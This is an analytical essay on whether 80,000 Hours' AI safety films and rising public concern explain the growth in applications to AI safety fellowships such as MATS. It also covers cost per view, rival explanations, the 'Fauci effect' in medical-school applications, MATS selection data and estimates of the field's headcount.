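The AI in Context team expected its first film to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, according to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025), written by Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme. A second film, about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", came out in October.

| | "AI 2027" | "MechaHitler" |
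|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Total cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |

Everything in the table except cost describes what people did on YouTube. Messinger gives no figures for clicks through to the 80,000 Hours website, course sign-ups, applications for career advice or career changes. She writes that the team lacks good data on who is watching and whether the films change what viewers do. The team also wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure what to ask them to do. In January 2026, when a reader asked what the programme was evaluating for, she replied that "we don't know how much impact we're having" and called this the team's biggest open question.

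The lack of data is less surprising given that Messinger had written in an earlier comment that the team was still finding out whether it could make good videos and wasn't yet focused on reaching the right audience. But 80,000 Hours could have tracked the path from the film to a job. A commenter on the launch announcement who opened the film found a prominent link to careers advice, and from there to vacancies. The commenter guessed that 1% of viewers might consider a new career, which would mean tens of thousands of people, but people consider many careers that they never apply for.

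If the average viewer watched 29% of the film, or about ten minutes, then at most 29% of views, or 2.6 million, can have covered the whole film. Another commenter mentions that the film points people to 80,000 Hours at the end, so most viewers probably stopped before then, unless they skipped ahead.

Counting advising applications after July 2025 wouldn't be enough to show the film's effect. Applications had already risen from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024, before the channel existed, so some further growth was likely without it. 80,000 Hours would need to know which applicants had seen the film and what they had planned before seeing it.

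### One application per 4,040 views

An illustration shows how few viewers would have to apply for the film to matter. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS received applications from 2,203 people. If the "AI 2027" film had produced one application for every 4,040 views, its 8.9 million views would have produced the same number:

8,900,000 ÷ 4,040 ≈ 2,203

There is no evidence that the film had this effect, or that it led to any of those applications. The rate is simply the one that makes the two figures match. Other rates are just as easy to imagine:

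| Views per application (invented) | Applications from 8.9 million views | Cost of the film per application |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,900 | $18 |
| 4,040 | 2,203 | $73 |
| 100,000 | 89 | $1,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | $18,000 |

One application per 4,040 views is a conversion rate of only about 0.025%, but 2,203 more applications would be a lot for a field this small. Even at one per 100,000, the film would have produced 89 applications, and if a few of those came from excellent researchers who would otherwise have done something else, the $160,000 could be well spent. At one per million, the film would be hard to justify as recruitment, though it might still be worthwhile as public education.

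Applicants are such a small fraction of the Americans worried about AI that national polls are a poor guide to who will apply. In September 2026, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That is about 170 million people, or 77,000 for every MATS applicant, even if all the applicants were American. The share could rise to 73%, adding about 27 million people, without any more applications. If a few thousand computer science students watched the same film, applications could double while the share stayed at 63%.

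The number of views also overstates the number of viewers, because some people watch twice. Some applicants who had seen the film would have applied without it. If that were true of nine in ten of the hypothetical 2,203 applicants, the film would have added about 220 applications, at a cost of roughly $730 each.

Surveying applicants would be cheaper than surveying viewers. MATS could ask everyone who applies which films, books and courses they knew before deciding to apply, and what they would probably have done otherwise. If 1% of 2,203 applicants named the film as a reason, MATS could interview those 22 people. A poll of 1,000 members of the public would be unlikely to include even one applicant.

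### What outreach costs

Without data on careers, people who evaluate AI safety videos mostly count viewing time. The most ambitious attempt is by Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, published in September 2025. They multiply the minutes that people spend watching a channel by three scores and divide by its cost:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

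Qa measures audience quality. It is 1 for a random person and higher for viewers who have more influence or are at a turning point in their careers. Qf measures how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, compared with an average Rob Miles video. Qm measures how much the evaluator agrees with the message, on a scale from −1 to 1. By this method, good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

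These scores are largely personal judgements. Chen and Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12 because several people had told them his videos were partly why they worked in AI safety. Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, got a 4. That difference alone makes a minute of Miles's videos count three times as much as a minute of Rational Animations. The difference is based on conversations with people already in the field, who may remember Miles because he was the first to make such videos. Chen and Abramovitch publish their spreadsheet so that readers can enter their own scores.

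Some of the underlying data were also wrong, according to one of the creators it evaluated, who wrote that the analysis had overstated the cost of their short videos threefold and understated viewing time tenfold. With corrected figures, the result rose from 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. An estimate that can change this much after one creator's corrections shouldn't determine which channels get funding.

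The two 80,000 Hours films look very cheap on a simpler measure, unadjusted viewing time. The film figures below come from Messinger's data, and the others are estimates by Chen and Abramovitch that exclude production costs.

| What the money buys | Minutes watched per dollar |
|---|---|
| "AI 2027" film | 525 |
| "MechaHitler" film | 144 |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 |
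| Paid promotion of a YouTube video | 8 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8 |

The "AI 2027" figure depends on the film's unexpected success. With 50,000 views, the most the team expected, and the same average watch time, each dollar would have bought about three minutes of viewing, less than an advertisement gets. A funder deciding whether to pay for the next film needs to know how often films fail as well as how well this one did. The second film's 2.7 million views suggest that the first wasn't just luck, but the channel already had an audience by then.

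Messinger writes that reasonable estimates value an hour of viewing at between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour on the 80,000 Hours website, because viewers pay less attention and are less likely to be the people the organisation wants to reach. She adds that the films reach more people who would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. At her reported cost of $0.11 per hour watched, the equivalent of one website hour would cost between $0.33 and $33. She considers even $33 good value compared with other programmes that 80,000 Hours thinks worthwhile.

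*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to Chen and Abramovitch, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. *Stop chasing views* argues that video-makers' impact lies in what viewers do that they wouldn't have done otherwise. This is the right standard for recruitment, but nobody has yet published the data needed to apply it to these films.

80,000 Hours tried to judge its paid advertising by the people it attracted. Over two and a half years, it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTube channels, about 30 times the cost of the film "AI 2027". The results generally met or exceeded its expectations until an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting particularly promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million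 a year to about $1 million and put more effort into content that people find for themselves, starting with video. It kept its programme of giving away books.

So 80,000 Hours moved from advertising, which had brought in disappointing users, to films, whose users it knew little about. The change may still have been right, because the films cost so little per hour of attention. But the films also benefited from the earlier advertising. 80,000 Hours had 279,037 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2022 and 562,535 two years later, and Messinger credits a newsletter sent to about 500,000 people with helping the first film become popular. Counting only the promising users among people who clicked on advertisements would leave out this benefit.

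### Why interested people don't apply

Some people who want to help don't know what is available. A comment on AI Safety Support's 2021 survey estimates from memory that between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed. That range is too wide to be much use, and the survey predates many of today's courses and fellowships. But the problem was at least partly a lack of information, which a link under a film could fix.

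*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* also reports that students and researchers at universities more often wanted reading lists, overviews of the field and project ideas. Industry professionals more often wanted jobs, internships, fellowships and credentials that would impress employers, and they were more concerned about funding. Only 31 academics and 89 industry professionals answered the question about what would help them, so these differences are rough.

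People who finish a course often depend on others to create openings. In a survey of 61 people connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, the vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. Many also planned to read further or pursue a degree, and only two said they would seek funding.

Others think they lack the skills. Some of the AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed in early 2022 said they felt unqualified to work on alignment. They had published machine learning research, so at least some were probably too modest or didn't know what the work involved. Only 39% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment before the interview, though this was before ChatGPT and the share is surely higher now. Most of the public, however, does lack the skills. In 2023 the typical MATS participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer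 science, mathematics or physics, and only a tenth of participants were undergraduates.

Pay puts off some groups more than others. The MATS grant in 2023 was substantially higher than a comparable academic salary, so a doctoral student might earn more by taking it, while a software engineer might take a large pay cut. Permanent jobs can pay well. 80,000 Hours advertised six kinds of role in August 2026 with London salaries between £78,000 and £130,000. Most of these posts listed London, the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington as preferred locations, but most also allowed remote work, though one required a weekly visit to a London studio. Someone caring for a parent in Ohio could apply for some of these jobs but not for a fellowship that requires months in Berkeley. The advertisements don't show how many people these conditions deter.

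Fear can also discourage people from applying. A commenter on the launch announcement felt "some dread" after watching the film and felt that nothing could be done. They also pointed out that many of YouTube's young viewers wouldn't finish college until after 2027. A student who takes the scenario's dates literally could reasonably conclude that she'll be too late, even though the field usually recruits people like her.

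Many people also doubt the argument. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed accepted that alignment was a real problem, some thought it would matter only in the distant future, and some dismissed it. A comment under *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* criticises the "AI 2027" film for not making clear how much the scenario depends on its authors' guesses. It cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that existing approaches were unlikely to lead to human-level AI. That survey came before the rapid progress of 2026, but the complaint about the film is still valid. A viewer who is persuaded by a confident story and later finds the objections on her own may feel misled and lose interest. Marius Hobbhahn, who discussed AI safety with more than 100 academics during his doctorate, advised explaining the case instead of trying to convince people, and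 found that papers accepted by the academic community were a good place to start.

Some people accept the argument about AI risk and refuse to apply for safety jobs at AI companies because of it. Several commenters on the launch announcement objected that 80,000 Hours was sending worried viewers to vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one called the industry "evil and reckless". An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that it doesn't list jobs improving the capabilities of the leading companies' models and tries to choose jobs that contribute meaningfully to safety. That won't satisfy people who think a safety team mainly makes a dangerous company look responsible. They may worry more about extinction than most applicants, yet have fewer jobs to apply for, because AI companies are among the largest employers of safety researchers.

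## Whether public concern explains the rise in applications

Applications to AI safety programmes have risen fast, and public concern may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did. Nearly all the growth that programmes have quantified came before the alarm of September 2026, and some of it came when fewer Americans feared extinction from AI than in 2023. At least seven other causes could have produced a similar rise.

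### How fast applications have grown

The most quoted figure comes from Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, who wrote in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (2025) that applications to MATS had been increasing by 70% a year. Two days later he passed on a figure from Josh Landes that applications to BlueDot Impact had been growing 4.7-fold a year. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd put MATS's growth at between 1.4 and 1.7 times a year, "depending upon how you slice it". He gave BlueDot's growth as 370% a year, which is equivalent to the earlier 4.7-fold figure.

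Kidd gave growth rates without the application counts behind them. BlueDot's rate of 4.7-fold annual growth can only describe a short period, because it would turn 1,000 applications into more than 100,000 in three years. Kidd said that growth like that couldn't continue.

For MATS there are now counts, in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| MATS programme | Completed applications | Change from the same season a year earlier |
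|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

Between summer 2024 and summer 2026, applications to MATS grew by an average of 37% a year. If they had grown by 70% a year, MATS would have had about 3,400 for summer 2026. Kidd's higher figure probably depends on starting earlier. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, lists 461 applicants for summer 2023. If that number is right and comparable, growth from then to summer 2026 averaged 69% a year, but much of it came in the first year, when applications grew to about two and a half times the 2023 number.

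The winter figures are a less reliable guide to the trend. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, people could apply for summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 at the same time, which may have affected how many applications each programme recorded. Adding each summer's applications to the following winter's avoids most of this problem. The combined total rose 33%, from 2,062 to 2,750.

"Applications" can also mean either first forms or completed applications. Kidd said on the podcast that MATS had accepted perhaps 4% or 5% of the people who filled in its first form for the last programme, but around 7% of those who completed the process. The first group must have been considerably larger than the second, so counting one group in one year and the other in the next could change the growth rate.

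Not all of these applicants are new. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. The five programmes in the table received 7,022 applications in total, from a smaller number of people.

The counts come from an internal analysis that MATS (2026) generated in May and that has no named author. Its remarks on applicants' education contradict its own table, which is a reason for caution, but the totals are simple and probably accurate.

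Other programmes have grown too. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that applications nearly doubled, from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. But GovAI also went from two fellowship rounds to three in 2025 and opened its first in Washington, so applications per round rose by only 24%, from 4,850 to 6,000. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications, up 35% on the year before. The foundation sees this as a sign of rapidly growing interest, but it was only the fellowship's second year, and new programmes usually become better known over time.

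BlueDot Impact has published little that would help check its own rate. Its undated *Announcing Incubator Week v2* mentions over 2,000 applications so far, apparently to two of its courses.

### What the timing rules out

MATS's application deadlines were 18 January for summer 2026, 7 June for its first autumn programme, and 6 September for winter 2027. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and Amodei's essay came out on 12 September, so neither can have prompted anyone to apply by those deadlines.

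Applications to the winter 2027 round could still reflect the break-ins that companies disclosed from July onwards. But even a large rise would be hard to interpret, because MATS had raised its monthly stipend from $5,000 to $6,400. To test whether the September warnings affected applications, researchers would need counts from courses, fellowships and jobs that took applications afterwards.

Earlier changes in public concern give a rougher test. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race fell from 43% in November 2023 to 37% in March 2025. MATS's summer applications rose 23% between April 2024 and April 2025, when by most accounts journalists had largely stopped covering the subject. So applications can grow without rising public fear. They grew faster over the following year, when concern rose to 45%, as we'd expect if fear brings in applicants.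 But with only a few polls and application counts to compare, this could easily be coincidence.

80,000 Hours released its "AI 2027" film in July 2025, between two MATS application rounds. Applications for summer 2025 had closed on 18 April, and people probably applied for winter 2026 that autumn. The winter round drew 11% fewer applications than the summer round, but 48% more than the previous winter's. Comparing the two winters is fairer because students are freer in summer, though the unusual arrangements for winter 2024–25 may have made that round's count too low. The film might have contributed to the increase between the two winters, but so might anything else that happened in that year.

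The best hint that publicity mattered is the rise in MATS applicants from 461 to 1,184 between summer 2023 and summer 2024, the first full year after the extinction statement. Higher pay doesn't explain the rise, since Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30 after the summer 2023 programme. But the figure of 461 comes from a machine-written wiki, and people's growing familiarity with ChatGPT and GPT-4 that year may also have contributed.

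The delay between becoming worried and applying weakens all these tests. If someone frightened by Hinton's warnings in May 2023 spent a year reading and another year finishing a degree, she would apply in 2025, when polls showed less concern. Long delays could hide a real effect of the 2023 warnings, or make growth that had another cause look like a late response to them.

### Other explanations

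Each of the other likely causes should leave a somewhat different pattern in the data.

| Possible cause | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| Visible AI progress | Growth across AI research, with jumps after new models |
| More money and places | Growth when programmes expand, and a steady number of applications per place |
| High pay at AI companies | Fastest growth in programmes that lead to company jobs |
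| Advertising by programmes | A jump when a campaign starts, among the people it reaches |
| A weak market for junior programmers | More applicants with software skills and no job |
| People applying to several programmes | More applications but not more people |
| AI writing tools | More applications that took little effort |

Of the other possible explanations, AI progress is the hardest to separate from public concern, because it increases both concern and applications. It has also influenced what programmes offer. BlueDot Impact (2025) says it decided to expand its courses after OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of o3, a model whose results surprised even experts.

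If progress is the main cause, other parts of AI should also have grown, and they have. The three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 38% more papers of all kinds in 2025 than in 2024. MATS's applications grew by 33% between its two comparable pairs of rounds. Papers and applications are very different measures, but MATS could have grown this much simply by attracting the same share of a growing number of machine-learning students.

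Applications to some programmes grew partly because the programmes offered more places. GovAI received 8,300 more applications, but it also ran an extra round. If that round drew 4,850 applications, in line with the 2024 level, it accounts for most of the increase and leaves about 3,450 for all other causes combined.

At MATS, applications grew faster than places. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows, or about 15 completed applications for each. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers, or about 17 applications for each. Offers and fellows aren't quite the same, but places can't have grown by much more than 29%, while applications grew by 52%. Places also depend on donors. Kidd described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving when he was raising money for the larger programmes of 2026, so public concern could raise applications by leading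 donors to fund more places.

High pay must attract some people. On the podcast, Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer joining a leading AI company could earn about $350,000, and that many mid-level safety staff earned over $1 million, though he said he had no private data. In MATS's summer 2026 round, 1,683 of 2,203 applicants chose its empirical track, which involves the kind of experiments AI companies hire people to run. Earlier rounds have no published track figures, so we can't tell whether that share has risen along with salaries.

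GovAI's growth of 24% per round isn't far below the 33% at MATS. Its fellows mostly do policy research and often go on to government or think tanks, which pay far less than AI companies and don't usually need programmers. GovAI should therefore have grown much more slowly than MATS if salaries or a shortage of junior programming jobs were the main cause of the rise. Salaries and the job shortage may still matter for technical programmes, and graduates who don't program may also have had trouble finding work.

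Advertising probably matters most at BlueDot, and Kidd thought it was the likely reason for BlueDot's extraordinary growth. The cookie notice on BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course page says that optional cookies help to "measure ads and link visits to applications", so BlueDot can probably estimate how many applicants its advertisements bring in. Publishing that number would settle much of the question for its courses.

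By Kidd's account, MATS had only just begun to advertise in January 2026. It had sponsored the NeurIPS conference, the podcast he was speaking on and several other venues. Advertising can't explain the earlier growth in applications, but it may explain some of the jump for summer 2026.

People who apply to several programmes can make the field seem to grow faster than it does. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to two fellowships one year, and the same 1,000 each apply to four the next. Every programme might truthfully report that its applications had doubled, although nobody new had become interested. Kidd encouraged listeners to apply to several programmes and named seven besides MATS. Programmes could compare encrypted lists of applicants' email addresses to count the people who applied to more than one, without revealing who they are.

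### Cheaper applications

Writing tools and simpler forms make applying easier, so people with only a mild interest may do so. MATS ran the written answers from its summer 2026 applications through Pangram, a program designed to detect AI-generated text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of the 2,104 applicants whose text it could analyse, or 37%. The share was 7% for one optional writing sample and about 51% for the questions on technical governance.

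If none of the 772 would have applied without AI help, MATS would have had 1,431 applicants, slightly fewer than in summer 2025. In that extreme case, writing tools would explain the entire increase over the year.

The real effect is surely much smaller. Many of the 772 would have written their own answers if they'd had to, and some applicants in 2025 must have used the same tools. Pangram also makes mistakes, and may flag people who wrote an answer in imperfect English and asked a chatbot to tidy it up. MATS has no scores for earlier rounds, so nobody knows how much the use of these tools has grown. The calculation shows only that applications could have risen 52% without any rise in the number of people willing to write one themselves.

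In the final days before the January deadline, MATS also told applicants that it had shortened the application and that most people finished it in one to two hours. According to its analysis, MATS deliberately took in more people than usual at the first stage and relied on later stages to narrow the pool. The largest rise in the table therefore came in a round with a shorter form, new advertising and more places, any of which would have increased applications even without public concern about extinction risk.

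### What would show an effect of publicity

The total number of applications can't separate publicity from everything else that changed in the same year. A better approach is to compare two groups that publicity reached to different degrees but that otherwise had much the same reasons to apply. The estimated effect is the difference between their growth rates:

effect of publicity = growth in the more exposed group − growth in the less exposed group

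Suppose that television in one country covers the September warnings every night, and applications from there rise from 200 to 300. In a second country, where television hardly covers them, applications rise from 100 to 130. (These numbers are invented.) Applications grew 50% in the first country and 30% in the second, so the estimated effect of the coverage is 20 percentage points, or 40 of the first country's 100 extra applications. The other 60 would probably have come anyway.

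Comparing applications from a country that had media coverage of the warnings with those from a country that didn't works only if both would have grown at the same rate without the coverage. Researchers can check whether the growth rates matched in earlier years. They also need to allow for people in the second country who saw the warnings on X, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. MATS could try this comparison because it accepts all nationalities and about half its fellows are international.

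A sudden event offers another way to test whether public concern raises applications. If a course accepts applications all year, its staff could compare the number received in the two weeks after Coxon's resignation with the number in the two weeks before, and with the same weeks in 2025. The comparison with 2025 would help account for the start of the university year. A fellowship with a fixed deadline is less suitable, since people tend to apply in the last few days whatever is in the news.

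Small programmes would struggle to detect anything but a large jump in applications. If a programme gets 50 applications in an average week and people apply independently, chance alone will usually produce anywhere from 36 to 64. The programme couldn't distinguish a rise to 55 from chance, although a 10% increase across the whole field would be important. To detect an increase of that size, several programmes would have to combine their daily counts.

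Even a clear jump in applications in September 2026 would not show which event caused it, because the resignation, Amodei's essay and heavy news coverage all came within about a week. It also wouldn't show whether publicity had attracted people who would not otherwise have applied or only persuaded people to apply a few months sooner. To answer that second question, researchers would have to keep counting applications and see whether they later fell below their usual level.

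Programmes could also ask every applicant the same question in every round, such as what had changed in the past year to make them apply. Applicants' answers will be imperfect, but if the wording stays the same, the errors should be similar each time, so a shift in the answers would be informative. For example, if 2% of 2,000 applicants named news coverage before September and 10% of 3,000 named it afterwards, the number naming it would have risen from 40 to 300. If applicants judged their own reasons correctly, news could then account for up to about 260 of the 1,000 extra applications.

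A programme can test the effect of its advertising more easily than the effect of Geoffrey Hinton's interviews, because it controls only the advertising and can randomise who sees it. BlueDot, for example, could show its advertisements in a random half of cities and compare applications from the two halves.

### The "Fauci effect" in medical schools

Applications to American medical schools also rose sharply in 2020, the first year of the covid pandemic, and that rise is much better documented. Admissions officers credited the example of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease doctor, and of hospital staff. Newspapers called the rise the "Fauci effect".

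The Association of American Medical Colleges runs a central application service for most US medical schools, so it can count each applicant once, however many schools they apply to.

| Year of entry | Applicants | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,030 | – |
| 2021 | 62,443 | +17.8% |
| 2022 | 55,188 | −11.6% |
| 2023 | 52,577 | −4.7% |

The timing fits the Fauci explanation. The number of applicants had barely changed for several years and then jumped in the first application season after the virus arrived. Admissions deans also said that applicants were writing about the pandemic as a reason to become doctors. But an applicant in 2020 would naturally mention the pandemic, even if she had decided to become a doctor years earlier.

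The main argument against this explanation is that applying to medical school takes long preparation. Applicants need several university courses in biology, chemistry and physics, an entrance exam and usually some experience with patients. Applications for 2021 entry opened only a few months after the first lockdowns, so hardly anyone who first thought of medicine in March 2020 could have been ready. Most of the extra applicants must already have been preparing, though Fauci may have persuaded some of them to go ahead.

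The pandemic also made applying easier and the alternatives less attractive. Many graduates take a year or two off before medical school to work or travel, but in 2020 there were far fewer jobs and flights. Students stuck at home had more time to fill in forms. Schools moved interviews online, which saved applicants the cost of travel, and some temporarily dropped the entrance exam requirement. Applications fell the following year, as we'd expect if many people had applied early.

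The number of people applying to law school also rose by about 13% that season, which Fauci's example does not explain. Subtracting that from medicine's 17.8% rise leaves about five percentage points that might be specific to medicine. This estimate is rough because the rise in law applicants may have had its own causes. One suggested cause was the death of Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg that September.

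The "Fauci effect" on medical school applications may be real, but it was probably much smaller than the headlines implied. Public concern could affect AI safety applications faster, because a programmer who already has the right skills can apply to MATS within hours of reading an alarming article, whereas a future doctor needs years of preparation. But an effect of the same size would be much harder to find in AI safety, because no central service counts each applicant only once and programmes change their terms from round to round.

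Despite the surge, the number of new medical students rose by only 1.9% in 2021, because the schools had few extra places.

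## Who is selected and hired, and how the field's makeup is changing

AI safety programmes have limited places, so whether a larger pool of applicants changes who gets in depends on how programmes choose. MATS made offers to 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 (5.7%). In summer 2022, when it first took open applications, it accepted about a third of applicants.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

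These figures and the application counts come from the same internal analysis, which MATS wrote to plan its next round of selection. The author criticises several parts of the process, so the analysis isn't promotional, but nobody outside MATS has checked the data.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
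| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got as far as a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

In the first stage, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more research tracks. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

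In the second stage, language models scored the remaining applications against set criteria. MATS gives the formula for the empirical track, by far the largest:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical execution score is for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. MATS also multiplies the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how close the applicant's experience is to the research they want to join. Suppose two applicants both score 4 for research skills, one for work on language models and the other for work on distant galaxies. The first gets 0.50 × 4 = 2 points and the second gets 0.50 × 4 × 0.6 = 1.2. To make up the difference, the astronomer would need to score about 2.3 points higher on technical execution.

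According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, the policy and governance tracks score applicants on analytical communication instead of technical execution. About 600 people advanced on their scores. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three other routes for people whose scores were too low.

In the third stage, applicants chose "streams", which are research groups led by one or more mentors. The streams reviewed their applicants, tested or interviewed some, and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports that about 394 people took a test of research taste, the ability to tell which research directions are promising, and about 82 took a policy writing test. Some mentors set their own tasks. Neel Nanda, for example, asks applicants to spend ten hours investigating something inside a model and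 then present what they found.

Of the applicants who chose the empirical track, 6.4% received an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap, but people with machine-learning skills seem to have been the most likely to get an offer.

MATS's selection process is much better at screening out weak applicants than at ranking strong ones. In three earlier rounds, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* calls fine distinctions within the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork". These studies could follow only people MATS had admitted, which makes any selection method look worse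 than it is. Still, MATS made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, well under a fifth, so it probably turned down some people who would have done about as well as some it accepted.

### Why people already in the field do better

Applicants could name two referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* shows that mentors' streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of the rest. The rate was 11.3% for applicants with a referee from a university machine-learning department, and lowest, at 4.4%, for those with a referee from an industry other than AI. A programmer at a bank who had just become worried about AI would probably be in the 4.4% group.

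People who have worked for an AI safety organisation may simply be better prepared. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* tests this on 86 fellows from the previous round. Mentors gave the 32 with an AI safety referee an average of 7.65 out of 10 and the other 54 an average of 7.31. The difference and the sample are both small. Once the study accounted for the reviewers' scores, knowing whether a fellow had an AI safety referee did not improve its predictions of the mentors' ratings.

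MATS's analysis still recommends showing reviewers more prominently which applicants have a referee from an AI safety organisation, because this is the easiest sign to obtain that a person is "in the field". If the reviewers' scores already contain the useful information, this could give insiders a further advantage without improving selection. That advantage has limits, though, as 140 of the 189 people on streams' lists had no such referee.

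MATS also asked applicants to put the risks from AI in order and scored how closely their order matched its own. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the best-matching fifth and 3.8% of those in the worst-matching fifth. Someone whose worry comes from news stories about jobs or deepfakes would probably order the risks differently from MATS. It is reasonable for a programme about severe harm to care about this, and an applicant can learn the arguments in a few weeks. The number of kinds of earlier AI safety activity that applicants listed made almost no difference to whether streams ranked them.

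MATS also reports that 15.2% of returning applicants made a ranked list, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some had improved since their last attempt, and others had probably come close before. People who first apply because of a burst of publicity may therefore not start to appear among the fellows until a year or two later.

### How many people work in the field

Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the number of people working on AI safety was growing by about 25% a year, citing work by Stephen McAleese. The underlying estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

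| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical (policy, governance, advocacy) | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The 2025 figures come from lists of 68 active technical AI safety organisations and 45 non-technical ones, compiled with web searches and an AI research tool. McAleese then used each organisation's website to estimate how many people there worked on safety.

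The individual estimates can be far off. The count gives the UK's AI Security Institute 50 technical staff, but the institute said it had more than 100. It lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at 18, not 10. Other estimates may be too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on risks from advanced AI.

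The count also omits several Chinese institutes, as well as people who study AI safety in organisations that don't use the label, such as a university group that calls its work machine learning. These gaps could be large, since most safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences have no link to a known safety organisation. The total is better read as the number of people at recognised AI safety organisations than as the number of people doing safety work.

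An estimate of 40% total growth a year is almost certainly too high. Organisations founded before 2022 account for about 250 of the 489 non-technical staff in the 2025 list, but the 2022 estimate for all non-technical staff was only 100. Either those organisations have grown to about two and a half times their 2022 size, or the 2022 estimate left out many of their staff. A curve fitted to technical headcount since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year, so Kidd's 25% is a sensible middle figure.

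Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. Another year of growth at 25% would bring the total to about 1,375.

### More applicants for each post

Kidd contrasted the field's 25% with the growth in MATS applications, which he expected to continue at about 50% a year. If applications grow 1.5 times a year and posts 1.25 times, the number of applicants per post grows by 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2 times a year. Over three years that is:

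1.2³ = 1.73

The starting numbers below are invented.

| Year | Applicants | Posts | Applicants per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 125 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 156 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 195 | 17.3 |

Even with almost twice as many posts, applicants per post would rise by 73% in three years, which is a large increase. This result is sensitive to the assumed growth rate of applications. MATS's completed summer applications grew by an average of 37% a year between 2024 and 2026, and at that rate applicants per post would rise by only 32% in three years.

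There may already be too many junior researchers for the posts available. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of people graduating from research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. If the field grows by 25% from 1,100, it gains 275 posts, or one for every seven to nine graduates. The true ratio is lower, because some graduates attended more than one fellowship or already had jobs, and people who leave the field create vacancies, but it would have to be much lower for everyone to find a post. Żurek adds that many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the people competing for jobs have already been heavily selected.

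### Why employers still report shortages

Employers with hundreds of applicants still say they can't find the people they need. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about this. Their main problem was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so an organisation with money for ten more staff may have time to train only two. It therefore looks for the few people who need hardly any supervision.

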